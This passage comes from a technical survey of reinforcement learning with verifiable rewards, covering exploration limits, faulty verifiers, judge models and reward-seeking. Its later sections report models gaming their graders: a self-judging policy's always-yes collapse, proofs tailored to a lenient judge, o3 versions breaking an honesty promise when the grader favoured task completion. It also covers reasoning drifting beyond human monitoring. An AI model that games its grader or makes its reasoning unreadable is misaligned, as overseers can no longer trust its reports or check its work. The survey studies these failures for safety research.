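A solution can also be new because the model has combined steps it could already perform separately. In the earlier example of a 20-step problem, doing each step more reliably raises the success rate from about one in a million to 12%. This would count as a new ability if measured by pass@k on the whole problem, but not if measured on the separate steps.

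In the strongest sense, a solution is new if the base model would not produce it in any practical number of attempts. If the base model's success rate were 10⁻¹², 100 million attempts, roughly the scale of Beam's whole training run, would have a 0.01% chance of producing the solution. DELTA's jump from zero to near-perfect accuracy is the best candidate described so far, but its 12,800 failed attempts cannot rule out an average success rate of 0.01%. The model may also have reached that accuracy by recombining skills it already had.

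### Training for too long

Pass@256 can fall overall even if training raises it on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fall comes mostly from overtraining, meaning further updates on problems where the measure in question can no longer improve.

A problem with success rate p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. The derivative with respect to p shows how much a small improvement is worth:

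d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 1 the derivative is 1 at every p, so the same increase in p raises pass@1 equally on easy and hard problems. For k = 256 it is 256 at p = 0 and about 0.0005 at p = 0.05. Ordinary training maximizes pass@1, so it keeps updating the policy on problems where pass@256 is already close to 1. Those updates add almost nothing to pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already samples most often.

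Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The base model failed 265 of the test problems in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these after two epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. Over the full run, it also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Training therefore reduced the total number of problems solved, even though the trained model solved some that the base model had not.

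Some of those gains may be due to chance. If a problem's success rate has not changed, a single success is as likely to fall in the second set of 256 attempts as in the first, but five successes would all fall in the second set only 3% of the time. Of the 70 problems solved after two epochs, 43 had a single success and only three had five or more. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training. Sampling the base model another 256 times on the same 265 problems would have been a useful control, because it too would have solved some of them.

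The other evidence comes from a trial that updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

The policy could not have learned from correct solutions to those problems, because there were none in the groups it trained on. GRPO would have made no update. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1, so training could only make the sampled errors less likely. That spreads probability over the alternatives, a few of which may be right. The trial is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but weaker evidence that the model acquired new reasoning.

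### Does one success in eight mean a problem is solved?

The overtraining argument depends on Chen and colleagues' strong claim that a problem is already saturated if any attempt in its group succeeds, so only groups where every attempt fails can extend what the model can solve. They infer this from the estimated success rate. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is 100% to 12 decimal places.

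But one success in eight is a very rough estimate. A problem with a much lower success rate will sometimes produce one too:

| True success rate p | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Pass@256 | Value of a small improvement, 256(1 − p)²⁵⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 22.6% | 198 |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | 72.3% | 71 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 92.4% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | 65.6% | over 99.99% | below 10⁻¹² |

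If a problem's true p is 0.005, pass@256 is only about 72%, and raising p to 0.006 would add about 6 points. Exploration is supposed to find lucky successes on such problems, and a rule that ignored every group with a success would discard them.

How often this happens depends on the training set. If it contains ten problems with p = 0.005 for every one with p = 0.125, about half of the groups with exactly one success come from the harder problems. The claim is therefore a fair approximation for a set like MATH, where the model soon solves most problems, but a poor one for a set of problems chosen because the model can barely solve them.

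Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, is more cautious than the claim. It treats the success rate p as uncertain, averages the value of an improvement over the plausible rates, and uses that average to weight each problem. With the default settings, a problem with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single success gets 2.1, and problems with four or more get zero.

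The method raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points on four benchmarks, and pass@256 was no more than half a point below the base model's on any of them. On three benchmarks, it essentially preserved what the base model could do. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30 in a single training run.

### Twenty solutions from a teacher

Training on a few outside solutions may help a policy begin to solve problems it never solves on its own. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model first attempts every training problem up to 256 times. The researchers then pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all. They train the model on a teacher's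 solutions to these 20 problems, then run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.

The test covered AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a total of 560 problems, with 256 attempts per problem for each model. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the number of unsolved cases fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the 538, which implies that they failed on 38 cases the base models had solved. That is nearly six gains for every loss, compared with more than three losses for every gain in ProRL.

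These counts are not exact. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the count lists 86.

A bigger doubt concerns the low starting scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. An older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 53% on the same exam with one attempt in tests by Wu and colleagues. Something in the setup, perhaps a short limit on response length or a strict answer format, must have held the base models back. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit or format the answer correctly.

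Even if the gains are real, the teacher supplied the missing solutions, so the study cannot show what a policy would find by exploring alone. It does support the view that a little outside help can make it possible to train on problems on which every attempt had failed, which fits the results with partial solutions and expert attempts.

### Searches that depend on each other

The sceptical results mostly concern models that answer in a single turn. An agent that can search for information has another resource, the number of times it may use its tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction.

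The second number, T, matters for questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. With T = 1, more attempts don't help unless the model can produce part of the answer without searching.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. They tested it on 100 problems of each of three kinds, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five rounds of search where search was available:

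| Kind of problem | Base model solves | After GRPO | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better from about four attempts onward. This reverses the usual pattern in math. Supervised training on the same 200 questions lowered the number solved from 77 to 73.

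With only six changes, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives a ten-to-two split, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The study also used one model, one training run of each kind and a collection of only ten paragraphs per question.

Zhai and colleagues say the base model cannot solve the gained problems at any sampling budget. Sixty-four failed attempts cannot establish this, because a success rate of up to 4.6% would still be plausible. Their own analysis also suggests that training recombined abilities the base model already had. The trained model's search queries were close to what the base model would write (perplexity 2.07), while its reasoning about the results was less close (3.08). They conclude that training shifted probability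 toward the base model's existing strategies.

### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary language

Another sign of new behavior is a change in how the model writes. The verifier checks only the answer, so the reasoning before it can become hard for people to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, propose that this happens when a task is new to the model, but not when training only has to bring out what the base model can already do.

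One study trained three small base models on GSM8K, using RLVR and supervised training with five random seeds each. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a correct answer in 61% of its responses but often went on to invent further questions, so it mostly had to learn to stop. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered correctly in only 8% and 3% of theirs.

To measure drift, the researchers showed three other language models part of a model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The result held when they compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from different supervised runs did, which suggests that each RLVR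 run drifted in its own direction.

This fits the idea that training can produce novel behavior, but only in a weak sense of "novel", because a model that is right in 8% of its responses might solve many of the problems if it had 256 attempts. The experiment also compares one easy model with two hard ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the task's novelty from other differences between model families.

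Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including both the reasoning and the answer. They infer from the theorem that developers must give up some performance to keep reasoning readable enough to monitor.

The theorem does not quantify how much a cap on drift reduces performance. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy writes exactly the reasoning they would write but gets the answer right more often. If errors don't depend on the reasoning, the policy's drift is 0.14 nats at 99% accuracy, 0.37 at 99.9% and 1.06 at 99.9999%. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, as the theorem requires, even though the reasoning stays the same. A cap of 0.37 nats lowers the highest possible accuracy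 by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.9%.

Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a policy that answers correctly must reason differently or use the same words with different meanings. This argument is plausible but separate from the proof. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show how much drift practical training needs, and they have not yet tested it experimentally. The nearest evidence they cite comes from DeepSeek-R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

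## Faulty verifiers and tasks without one

Most of the methods so far treat an attempt as correct whenever the verifier accepts it. This works well enough on problems the policy often solves, but on problems it almost never solves, which are the main reason to explore, correct attempts may be rarer than wrong ones that pass.

### When most rewarded attempts are wrong

Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts at a problem is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 1 in 200 of the wrong ones. Out of 200,000 attempts, it accepts all 200 correct ones and 999 of the 199,800 wrong ones, so about five in six rewarded attempts are wrong.

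This verifier gives the right verdict on 99.5% of attempts. The trouble comes from the policy's low success rate:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |

Real test suites show the same pattern. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs that pass a problem's public tests are correct. With Qwen3-4B, the public tests accepted 12% of the wrong programs on TACO and 9% on CodeContests, two sets of competitive programming problems. Of the accepted programs, 65% were wrong on TACO and 21% on CodeContests. Most of this difference arose because TACO's problems were harder for the model, since the figures imply that about 6% of its attempts were correct on TACO and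 25% on CodeContests.

Methods that strengthen exploration can make a faulty verifier more harmful. A more varied policy makes more kinds of errors, so it is more likely to make one that the verifier wrongly accepts. Novelty bonuses then give extra reward to unusual attempts. GRPO also gives a lone accepted attempt in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.87, whether or not it is correct. In the example, a group of 16 contains a correct attempt 1.6% of the time and a wrongly accepted one 7.7% of the time.

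The faulty attempts can then crowd out the correct ones, as method A crowded out method B in the earlier example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same growth rule for GRPO, in which a behavior grows in proportion to its share of attempts times its average advantage. If a single faulty method produces all the false acceptances, it starts five times as common as the correct method and has the same advantage, so it grows five times as fast. In the simplified policy from that example, the faulty method is more than 100 times as common as the correct one by the time 90% of attempts pass.

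The model is also more likely to learn the faulty method than the correct one in the first place. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed, and about 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning it. To reach that threshold, the faulty method in the example would need about 455 groups of 16, and the correct one about 2,200. The threshold depends on the learning rate and the model, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the faulty method would reach any such threshold first.

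### What a false rejection costs

If a verifier rejects one in five correct attempts at random, a success that would take an average of 1,000 attempts to find takes 1,250. When every other attempt in the group also fails, the rejected attempt has an advantage of zero, so the policy misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false.

Wrong rejections do more harm when they follow a pattern. An answer matcher that rejects every fraction never rewards a correct answer written as one, however many attempts the policy makes. Similarly, an incomplete type checker blocks the same valid programs every time during decoding. If another attempt in the group passes, training also makes the wrongly rejected solution less likely.

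False rejections are also harder to notice than false acceptances. Someone who reads a sample of accepted attempts will find the wrong ones if they are common. To find a correct solution that was rejected, they would have to search through all the rejected attempts, and on a hard problem nearly all of those are wrong.

### A fixed rule can be consistently wrong

Because a deterministic verifier repeats its errors, it can do more harm in training than one that errs at random.

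Suppose two verifiers each accept 1 in 200 wrong attempts. The first makes its errors at random, so any wrong method earns an average reward of 0.005. The mean reward over all attempts is about 0.006, so the average advantage is −0.001 for the wrong method and +0.994 for the correct one. Five in six rewarded attempts are still wrong, but over enough samples their effects cancel out and training favors the correct method.

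The second verifier is a fixed test suite that always accepts the same faulty programs. Those programs have the same average advantage as correct ones, +0.994, and more sampling only reinforces them.

A language model acting as judge usually makes both random and systematic errors. Its verdicts vary from run to run, and they are also consistently biased, for instance toward a certain style of writing. Averaging several verdicts reduces the random errors but not the bias.

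Determinism is still useful because developers can reproduce an error and correct it. In the earlier task of finding the second-largest number, adding one test with a repeated number exposed three faulty programs.

### Specifications that promise too little

Even a sound program verifier such as Dafny can reward useless code if the policy writes the specification. Suppose a function should return the second-largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be in the list. A function that returns the first item meets this specification, and Dafny correctly accepts the proof. Ma and colleagues' audit of verified code catches a weakened specification by comparing it with the original, but there is no original to compare with when the policy writes the specification itself.

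In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code. They used supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with feedback from Dafny. The models wrote no reasoning in ordinary language.

Dafny's acceptance is a poor measure of how much a specification covers, so Yan and colleagues also compare each specification with a reference. They count the specifications that Dafny verifies and, separately, those that are also stronger than the reference. A specification is stronger if it covers more inputs or guarantees more about the result. For example, if the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, a stronger specification would add that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger than the result.

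Yan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased the share of specifications in the top category on DafnyComp, their benchmark of programs that combine several functions. They interpret this as an early sign of exploration because the models went beyond the reference specifications.

The comparison depends on the quality of the references, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated when it annotated the roughly 20,000 functions in the dataset. A specification could therefore beat its reference and still leave out something important. Writing references by hand would be slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 entry-level programs.

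They also propose a stricter check for future systems, in which software would derive one specification from the user's request and another from the code, then prove the two equivalent. A program that does less than the user asked would fail this check, provided the software had translated the request correctly.

### Learning only from rejections

Public tests are much better at showing that a program is wrong than that it is right. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability: a rejection is reliable, but an acceptance means only that the checks found no error. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO, November 2026), therefore never directly reinforces an accepted attempt. It works as follows:

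1. Sample G attempts at a problem and run the available checks.
2. Count the accepted attempts, c, and give the group a weight of c ÷ G.
3. For each rejected attempt, compute Δ, the log of its probability under the current policy minus the log of its probability under a reference model.
4. Add a loss of (2 ÷ β) × ln(1 + e^(βΔ)) for each rejected attempt, where β is a constant.
5. Divide the total loss by G, multiply it by the group's weight, and update the policy to reduce it.

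The loss pushes down the log-probability of a rejected attempt with a force of 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the attempt and the reference model's. With β = 1, the force is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.18 when the policy's is a tenth of the reference model's. The push therefore weakens as the policy makes an error rarer.

NOPO also weights each group, because making an error less likely moves probability to other responses and the loss doesn't determine which ones. If the group contains accepted attempts, some of that probability is likely to go to responses like them. If every attempt fails, the policy might move from one error to another, so NOPO gives the group a weight of zero and, like GRPO, learns nothing from it.

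NOPO also can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones that pass. In a policy with a separate score for each option, lowering the score of a rejected option multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. In the example with five wrong attempts that pass for every correct one, that ratio would therefore stay the same, whereas ordinary training increases it to more than 100 to one. If only accepted attempts remained, one in six would be correct, so a single attempt would usually fail, but 16 attempts would include a correct one 95% of the time.

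The results fit this account fairly well. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in k attempts. The w-Reinforce method gives accepted attempts a small positive weight and rejected ones a larger negative weight.

| Method | CodeContests, k = 1 / 16 / 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 / 16 / 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% / 41.2% / 51.1% | 26.0% / 34.4% / 42.3% |
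| GRPO | 37.2% / 43.8% / 48.5% | 29.4% / 36.2% / 41.7% |
| w-Reinforce | 22.4% / 47.6% / 63.6% | 26.2% / 38.5% / 48.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% / 50.5% / 67.0% | 25.3% / 39.6% / 50.9% |

NOPO hardly changed single-attempt accuracy but did best at k = 16 and above. GRPO had by far the highest single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests despite its faulty rewards, probably because most of the programs accepted there were correct.

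GRPO's gains did not carry over to other problems. The model trained on CodeContests with GRPO averaged 23.3% pass@16 on three other coding benchmarks, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model and 29.5% for the model trained with NOPO.

Xu and colleagues also tested two weaker kinds of check. For logic puzzles, a program checked only the format and some of the constraints. For olympiad math, the model looked for errors in its own solutions. Across all five benchmarks, average pass@16 for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 46.9% to 52.9% with NOPO and to 48.9% with GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44.9% to 52.1% with NOPO and to 48.3% with GRPO.

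GRPO beat NOPO only with the larger model on olympiad math, 77.0% to 76.5%. The model flagged only 9% of its wrong solutions there, so NOPO had few rejections to learn from.

It is less certain why NOPO improves results. Training against failures tends to preserve variety even with an accurate verifier, so a higher pass@k does not show that the method works by avoiding false acceptances. In Xu and colleagues' results, w-Reinforce achieves more than half of NOPO's average gain, although it still rewards accepted attempts. Repeating the runs with complete tests would help separate the two effects.

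Xu and colleagues conclude that NOPO solves problems the base model cannot solve even with hundreds of attempts. This conclusion is too strong, because 512 failed attempts at a problem are still compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6%.

NOPO also requires the verifier's rejections to be correct. Well-designed tests meet this requirement, but many math answer matchers reject some correct answers. If a matcher rejects correct answers because of their notation, NOPO would train the policy to avoid them.

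### Judging a response by checklist

For some tasks, no program can check even part of the work. EVOL-RL replaces the verifier with a majority vote, but a language model acting as judge is a more common substitute.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) introduced Soft-RLVR for training models to follow complex instructions. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, which stays fixed throughout training. A judge model decides several times whether a response meets each requirement, and the software combines its answers into one verdict per requirement. The reward is the share of requirements met. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 0.67.

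Averaging over the checklist reduces the effect of the judge's random errors. If the errors on the K items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K). The drawback is that an incomplete response earns partial credit.

Dash and colleagues work out when the checklist is still the better choice. Suppose it has five items and the judge is right about each item 90% of the time. A response that meets four of the five should earn 0 under a strict standard, but its expected reward is 0.74. By their formula, the checklist is guaranteed to give a more accurate update than a single pass-or-fail judgment only if the single judge would accept such a response at least 60% of the time. The threshold falls to 12% for a response that meets only one item, so checklists are least reliable for near misses.

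Soft-SVeRL uses the policy itself as the judge. This removes the need for a second model, but training then changes the judge too, so the policy can raise its reward either by writing better responses or by judging more leniently.

Without safeguards, the second effect outweighed the first. The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, while the model rated its own responses more favorably. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse.

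The model also trains as a judge on labeled and replayed examples, and a penalty discourages it from accepting everything. Self-verification reportedly needs such protections to work.

The largest improvement they report, 11.1 points on IFEval, came from Soft-RLVR, whose judge is separate from the policy. This is good evidence that training can work without a deterministic verifier, although the task has one. Its fixed rules were not used in the reward, but they provided the final scores and exposed the collapse. Most tasks that need a model as judge have no such rules.

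### Revising an attempt to meet a rubric

A checklist can also guide what the policy tries next. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HeRL, which uses a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. A model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

HeRL selects the failed attempts with the highest reward in each group. It prompts the policy to revise each one, given the attempt and its unmet criteria. It then adds the best revision to the group for training.

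A failed attempt also earns a small bonus if its revision improves on it:

new reward = old reward + 0.05 × (revision's reward − old reward)

If an attempt scores 0.6 and its revision scores 0.9, the attempt's reward becomes 0.615. A failed attempt that the policy can improve therefore earns slightly more reward than one with the same score that it cannot improve.

This resembles using error messages to repair proofs, except that the feedback comes from a rubric instead of Lean. On 500 medical questions from HealthBench, guided revision met the rubric more often than independent sampling with the same number of attempts. Branching at high-entropy tokens did worse than independent sampling, which is further evidence that randomness at single tokens is a poor way to explore.

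When HeRL trains on a revision, it keeps the earlier attempt and the unmet criteria in the context, which directly teaches the policy to improve an answer with feedback. HeRL also trains on the policy's ordinary attempts, but the policy may not learn to write the revised answer without that context.

In tests on medicine, writing and instruction following, Zhang and colleagues report larger gains with their method than with supervised training, preference training or ordinary reinforcement learning using the same kind of rubric.

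The reward formula uses the judge's verdict on every criterion, so it doesn't protect against a judge that is too lenient. Showing the policy the unmet criteria may increase the risk, because a revision can address a criterion's wording without fixing the underlying problem. Results on open-ended questions are weak evidence against this, since they are also judged against a rubric. The researchers tested for side effects on benchmarks with fixed answers, which don't need a rubric but measure different skills.

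### Judges for mathematical proofs

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *MaxProof* describes how MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M3 model to write such proofs, using other companies' leading models as judges.

An earlier attempt with the M2 model used a single judge with a grading scheme. Training scores rose, but the share of proofs that scored high in training and low with an independent scorer grew from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs also became nearly three times as long and converged on a standard layout. The policy had adapted to what the judge rewarded without a matching improvement in its mathematics.

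For M3, MiniMax prioritized avoiding false acceptances, even if that meant more false rejections. Fixed rules first score obviously defective outputs zero. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a uniform format to reduce the influence of style. Three differently configured judges score the result from 0 to 1, some with a grading scheme and some without, and the lowest score becomes the reward.

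Taking the lowest score from several judges can help a great deal when correct proofs are rare. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and 1 in 1,000 attempts is correct. With one judge, 99% of accepted proofs are wrong. If three judges err independently and all must agree, 58% of accepted proofs are wrong, but the judges accept only 73% of correct proofs. The improvement would be much smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

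MiniMax also discards groups whose scores are nearly equal, because small differences are mostly noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn that noise into full-sized advantages.

The company then trained a separate version of M3 as a verifier. The verifier has to list the errors in each proof before giving a verdict. 70% of its reward depends on matching the errors in the reference analysis and 30% on matching the verdict, so guessing the verdict earns little. The reference analyses come from the strictest of the earlier judges, so the trained verifier can learn any mistake those judges made consistently.

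A third version of M3 learned to repair faulty proofs. MiniMax merged all three into the final model and added an evolutionary search. The search starts with 32 proofs, checks each one four times, and runs up to ten rounds of repairs and rewrites. It stops early only if at least two proofs pass all their checks, because a single perfect score might be an error. The model then compares the best proofs in pairs to choose a winner.

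With this search, M3 exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the stricter judging contributed. On some problems, the search had found a better proof than the one the model finally chose. The M2 run is still the best evidence for caution about judges, because an independent scorer revealed a problem that the training score had hidden.

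### Models that side with their grader

A correct verdict does not show why the policy produced the attempt. One policy may try to do what the user wants, and another may try to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, the two behave alike and earn the same reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards a certain behavior and users or developers who prefer the opposite. The other set reversed both preferences. The more the two copies' behavior differed in the direction their graders supposedly rewarded, the more the model was seeking reward.

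They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a range of coding tasks, later versions also tended to do what the grader rewarded more often than earlier versions did.

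Faulty rewards appear to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which difference matters.

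*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was rare at first.

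The growth rule from the Beam report shows why this could happen. Suppose that in each environment, 1% of attempts use a trick that works only there, 0.1% use a general strategy that works everywhere, and both earn the same advantage. With five equally common environments, each trick appears in 0.2% of all attempts, so it grows twice as fast as the general strategy. With 100 environments, each trick appears in only 0.01% of all attempts, so the general strategy grows ten times as fast as any one trick.

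The same calculation applies to useful general habits, such as testing a program before submitting it. Seeking reward earns more than honest work only where the grader rewards something other than the intended task, so reducing false acceptances should weaken the pressure to seek reward. This reduction would not remove a reward-seeking tendency that the policy had already learned.
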